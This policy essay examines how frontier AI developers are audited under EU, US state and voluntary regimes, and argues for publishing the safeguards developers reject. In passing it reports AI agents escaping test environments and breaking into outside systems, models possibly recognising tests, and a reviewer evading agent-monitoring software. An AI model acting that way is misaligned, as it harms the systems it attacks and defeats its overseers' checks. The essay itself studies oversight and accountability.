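A process audit examines how a company made its decisions, while an outcome audit examines what happened as a result. Most of the platform auditors did process audits. The EU's detailed rules partly encouraged this. They require auditors to analyse whether measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but most of the instructions concern how the company reached its conclusions.

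The Commission has relied more on outcomes. It had an independent organisation buy products from the online marketplace Temu before fining the company €200m in May 2026. *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests and that many baby toys were dangerous. Temu's official risk assessment had underestimated these dangers. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024.

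In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550m for failing to assess and reduce similar risks. AliExpress had judged its moderation by a single number, which did not properly measure whether banned products reappeared in similar forms. The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* reported that the Commission's own tests found many illegal products still circulating. AliExpress responded to this evidence about outcomes by defending its process, saying the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework", according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The company's first auditor had declined to judge its compliance with the same duties.

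The Commission also examines the reasoning behind companies' assessments. In preliminary findings about children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram, it called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, takes this as a sign that companies can no longer rely on opaque internal judgements.

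Outcome audits are harder for rare catastrophes, because nobody can wait for one to happen. An auditor can test the safeguards instead, for example by trying to get past a model's filters. If the filters block all of 300 attempts, their true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 300 would take about 900 attempts, all blocked. Real attackers may also use tricks that the auditor hasn't thought of.

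Even a perfect measurement of the filters would not show whether the company should have done more. A failure rate of 1 in 300 might be the best anyone can achieve, or another £1m might have halved it. In the invented options record, an auditor doing an outcome audit would have measured the filters and missed the training data. An auditor doing a basic process audit would have found four options, each with a cost, a decision and a reason, and might well have passed them all. The auditor found the bad refusal only by asking what the £90m was for. An auditor with limited time could choose a few refusals at random each year and rework them in the same way, so the developer would have to be ready to defend every one.

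## Who checks frontier AI developers, and what do they have to publish?

The European Union's AI Office has the widest powers to inspect frontier models and can demand further safeguards in serious cases. American states mostly receive summaries, and private reviewers see only what the developer agrees to show them. No rule now in force clearly requires developers to list the safeguards they rejected. The most thorough outside reviews so far come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its main conclusions are about how large a risk is and don't settle whether another safeguard would have been worth adopting.

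The table covers the main checks in force, agreed or proposed in December 2026.

| Check | Does an outsider see the evidence? | Does anyone judge whether the developer should have done more? | Must the developer list refused measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, the AI Office and usually an outside evaluator | The AI Office can, if it has serious concerns | No, but it must keep track of key decisions |
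| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The state receives summaries | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new state office will assess developers | Not against any set standard | No |
| Illinois's annual audits (from 2028) | Yes, an independent auditor | Probably not | Probably not |
| Joint Commitment (signed September 2026, voluntary) | Yes, an auditor the company chooses | No, only whether its controls work as intended | No |
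| Anthropic's draft federal bill (not law) | An evaluator would | Probably not | Probably not |

In the earlier example, a developer's model helps with biological weapons in 1 in 300 attempts, and the developer turns down a cheap second filter. Under most of these rules, nobody outside the company would learn that the filter had been an option.

### What the AI Office can see and demand

A developer that follows the EU's Code of Practice sends the AI Office a Model Report when it releases a model. Under Measure 7.2, "Reasons for proceeding", the developer must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how it decided to go ahead. The report also describes the safeguards the developer adopted and their limitations, but it can omit the safeguards the developer rejected.

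The developer may still have a record of refusing the second filter, because the Code also requires developers to keep track of key decisions in how they handle systemic risk and to show these records to the AI Office on request. The refusal could count as a key decision, but the developer might say that it never treated it as one. An official would also need a reason to ask about a filter that the Model Report does not mention.

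Appendix 3.5 of the Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model too. A developer can go without them if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The evaluators test the model and its safeguards, so they might confirm the 1 in 300 figure without hearing of the proposal to improve it.

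The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The recitals in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also state that the Act's confidentiality rules protect whatever developers send to the AI Office.

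The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, restrict or withdraw a model, and seek fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets it ask for further safeguards where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This power suits cases where a dangerous model has weak defences, but it would be hard to use against a developer whose risk is 1 in 300 and that has only passed up a cheap improvement.

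The Commission may soon use these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, because both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the AI Office could question how a developer protects its customers but not how it conducts research.

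Staffing matters as much as legal powers. In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also wanted the unit to offer much higher pay, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, because it would compete with developers for the same specialists.

### What the states receive

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Besides its framework, a large developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company,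 but the public does not see these summaries.

The law lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and describe in general terms what they removed and why, so readers can tell that something is missing. But developers don't have to write about safeguards that managers rejected, so readers can't learn from the redactions that those safeguards were left out.

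Developers also choose which document the state can hold them to. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's safety record whom thezvi quotes, objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance is weaker than its main safety policy and sets no binding rules for models the company uses internally. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first widely reported allegation under SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when a model could also work independently over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.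 The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Both sides argued about what OpenAI had promised because that is the question under SB 53. A British regulator could have asked OpenAI to show why adding the safeguards was not reasonably practicable, regardless of what its framework meant.

New York's amended RAISE Act adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will assess large developers and publish a report each year. Its staff could compare companies and notice that one lacks a filter the others use, but they will have no legal standard for deciding whether that company should have one. Developers must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

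Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what auditors have to check. An early version of SB 53 also included annual audits, in which the auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol. If auditors in Illinois check the same thing, the developer without the second filter will pass, because it never promised to install one.

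Congress could override parts of these laws. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October, would have outside evaluators examine developers but would not require the evaluators to be licensed. The government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is much harder than showing that a developer had skipped a worthwhile precaution. thezvi did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

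### The Joint Commitment's auditors

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, as the document is called, the companies agreed to four layers of checks:

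1. controls that monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by December 31 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

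The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The company sets the intended standard. If it intends its filter to stop 99 in 100 attempts and the filter stops 299 in 300, the auditor should report that the control works. A company with a much lower standard could receive an equally good report.

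Even so, this kind of audit would catch some serious failures. In May 2025, Anthropic began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, the filters did not cover 133 million chats with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had already decided that the filters were worth having, so an auditor would only have had to check where they were running, and could have found the gap much sooner.

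The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praises the accord for letting companies choose auditors who need no government licence, which avoids a slow, rigid approval system. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks its public promise. But it points out that nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are "robust", or what the penalties would be. A new developer that never signed the accord would have no obligations under it.

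A licensed auditor can lose its licence for approving bad work, which gives it a reason to risk annoying a client. Without licences, auditors lack this incentive, a drawback that Cato does not discuss. Nothing in the accord's four layers prevents an AI developer from replacing a critical auditor, as the platform X did under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Cato also expects the audits to help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. The audits would do this well if a company had ignored its auditor's report of a broken control, but much less well if it had considered a better control and rejected it, unless someone had recorded that decision.

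### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes more in its Risk Reports than these rules require. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to July 15, including Model 2, which it has no plans to release. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters.

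In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, a frequent critic, writes that he was sceptical at first but came to find the report useful because the company revealed a lot of information, some of it alarming, that it could have withheld. His approval assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the most alarming information, which only someone with access to the company's internal records could check.

The report's structure limits what anyone could learn from such a check. Anthropic divides its case on misalignment into eight claims, none of which requires it to discuss other defences it could have used. It also lists weaknesses in its argument, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and includes its own model Claude's review of the assessment.

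### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed two parts of the August report, with very different levels of access for each. Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report when they reviewed the part on misaligned models, and they describe the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments. METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi.

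Jurkovic and colleagues expect better terms in future, because Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for outside evaluators. The public can see that Anthropic did not veto this review, but if a company vetoed a harsher one, the public might never know it existed. These reviewers also saw only the report, so they could not examine any safeguard that Anthropic had considered but left out of it.

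The second review, published on November 5, covered automated AI research. METR found that the risk was low but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Four researchers spent 11 weeks on the wider investigation behind this review. They saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff surveys and figures for spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share even with METR.

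Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and the material it cut from a report of about 100 pages included most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. This is much better than silent editing, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

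METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but the public version leaves out most of the reasoning behind that figure.

METR's main conclusions in both August reviews are about the size of the risk and, in the second, also about whether the models had passed a threshold. These conclusions don't establish whether Anthropic should have reduced the risk further, because a precaution that requires little money or effort can be worth taking even when the risk is low.

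METR's review of Anthropic's February report came closer to that question. Under the heading "Risk reduction recommendations", METR (2026) recommended gathering better evidence, through larger and better-designed staff surveys and other measures that would give earlier warning of progress. It did not recommend a new safeguard there.

That review still shows that an outsider can find flaws in a developer's argument about risk. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second version of its review to cover the changes. Nobody had to prove that Anthropic had acted unreasonably for the company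 to correct its argument.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed in August while gathering material for METR's review. They contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The fourth case had gone unnoticed since January and might have stayed hidden for much longer without the review.

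### Reviews at OpenAI, Google and Meta

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence. According to a repost of METR's announcement, each company could decide which of its own secrets METR made public, but none could edit the report. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

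These terms compare well with those for the misalignment review at Anthropic in October, since no company could edit the report. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also now accepted this kind of scrutiny at least once, so a company that later refuses it could hardly claim that outside review is impossible.

As part of METR's work at Anthropic, one of its researchers spent weeks inside the company trying to get past the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher succeeded with modest effort, but METR (2026) concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same without being caught. This test comes closer to assessing whether more was worth doing, because it identified a weakness that Anthropic could fix. Anthropic still had to decide whether the fix was worthwhile.

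OpenAI has had outside reviews of individual models too. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about how far METR could trust the results. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). A checklist takes a company little time and could easily include a question about safeguards the company has refused, although METR would have to trust the answer or ask for supporting documents.

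*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that officials could assess the model's abilities. OpenAI released it publicly on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of concerns about their hacking ability. Such requests can delay a dangerous model's release, but the public doesn't learn from them what the developer could have done to make it safer.

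### How independent the reviewers are

METR takes no money from AI companies, which removes the most obvious pressure on an auditor, but it depends on those companies for access. A company that dislikes a review can share less next time, and outside Europe this will rarely break any law. Anthropic has compared outside evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts METR's dependence on companies with bank examiners' independence.

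The small number of experts also makes conflicts of interest more likely. During the November investigation, one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed the offer, and its new policy would require someone in that position to withdraw. None of its staff owned shares in Anthropic at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Nuclear inspectors also come from a small profession, but they are under less pressure to please operators because the law gives them access whatever the operator thinks of their last report.

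Anthropic is now giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. Someone who works inside the company every day could hear about a rejected safeguard that a finished report might leave out. They would also make friends there, which could make them less willing to criticize the company. Rotating the staff would reduce that risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

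Reviews this deep would be difficult to repeat everywhere. Four people spent 11 weeks, nearly a year's work for one person, on one kind of risk at one company. The EU's Code names four kinds of systemic risk (biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), and its drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 developers. Reviewing all four risks every year at 15 developers would take about 60 full-time staff. That is more than half of the 100-person unit its drafters recommended, so the AI Office would have to choose which risks and developers to review this closely.

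### Should developers publish what they refused?

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. An attacker could learn from a full options record which defences a model lacks. The invented record in the previous section, for example, shows that the developer's staff review only 1 per cent of flagged conversations. It also gives the price of a complete training run, which competitors would like to know.

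Anthropic defended its November redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. The second argument is strong for methods that make models more capable, but much weaker for safeguards, because risk falls when a competitor copies a good filter. Anthropic has also promised to try to match competitors' better safeguards, and it can keep that promise only if it learns what they use and roughly what they pay.

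In November, OpenAI released a study of how much AI was speeding up its own research, with richer data than the public version of METR's report, according to Mother Jones. The study found only a small increase in the pace of progress on a similar measure. This suggests that a developer can release more than Anthropic did. But a company that finds a small effect has less reason to withhold data, and OpenAI wrote this study itself.

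A published record could also harm a company in court. After an attack, the victims' lawyers would quote the entry showing that the developer considered a filter and decided against it. The company's own lawyers might advise managers to write nothing down, or to approve only a bland version. In Britain, having no record is also dangerous, because the burden of proof is reversed and falls on the company. American developers usually face no such burden, so a rule requiring them to keep a record would need to penalize omissions.

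The argument for publishing the record is that outsiders could check it. A competitor's engineers could point out that a safeguard the developer calls impracticable costs them very little. Academics could notice that a quoted cost includes a training run the company would have paid for anyway. The public database of American air permits already serves this purpose. If the records are secret, only a regulator can make these comparisons.

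Developers could publish most entries without revealing much. For each safeguard it refused, the developer could describe the safeguard in general terms, give its cost as a range, explain the refusal in a sentence or two, and state what would make it reconsider. The regulator would receive the full version, including anything that might help an attacker. Developers could sometimes cite security to hide embarrassing refusals, so somebody independent should compare the two versions.

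METR did something similar in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version and judged the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). A reviewer could apply the same method to an options record and tell the public whether the developer had withheld anything without a good reason. In more serious disputes, Congress could demand the originals, as thezvi has urged it to do with METR's full November report.

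Some information also becomes less sensitive over time. A developer that replaces its models every few months could publish a fuller record a year after each release, once it had changed the filters and the training costs were out of date. Readers could then also check whether the developer's conditions for reconsidering a rejected safeguard had been met. For example, if it had refused a safeguard until the price halved, and the price had since halved, they could ask what the developer did next.
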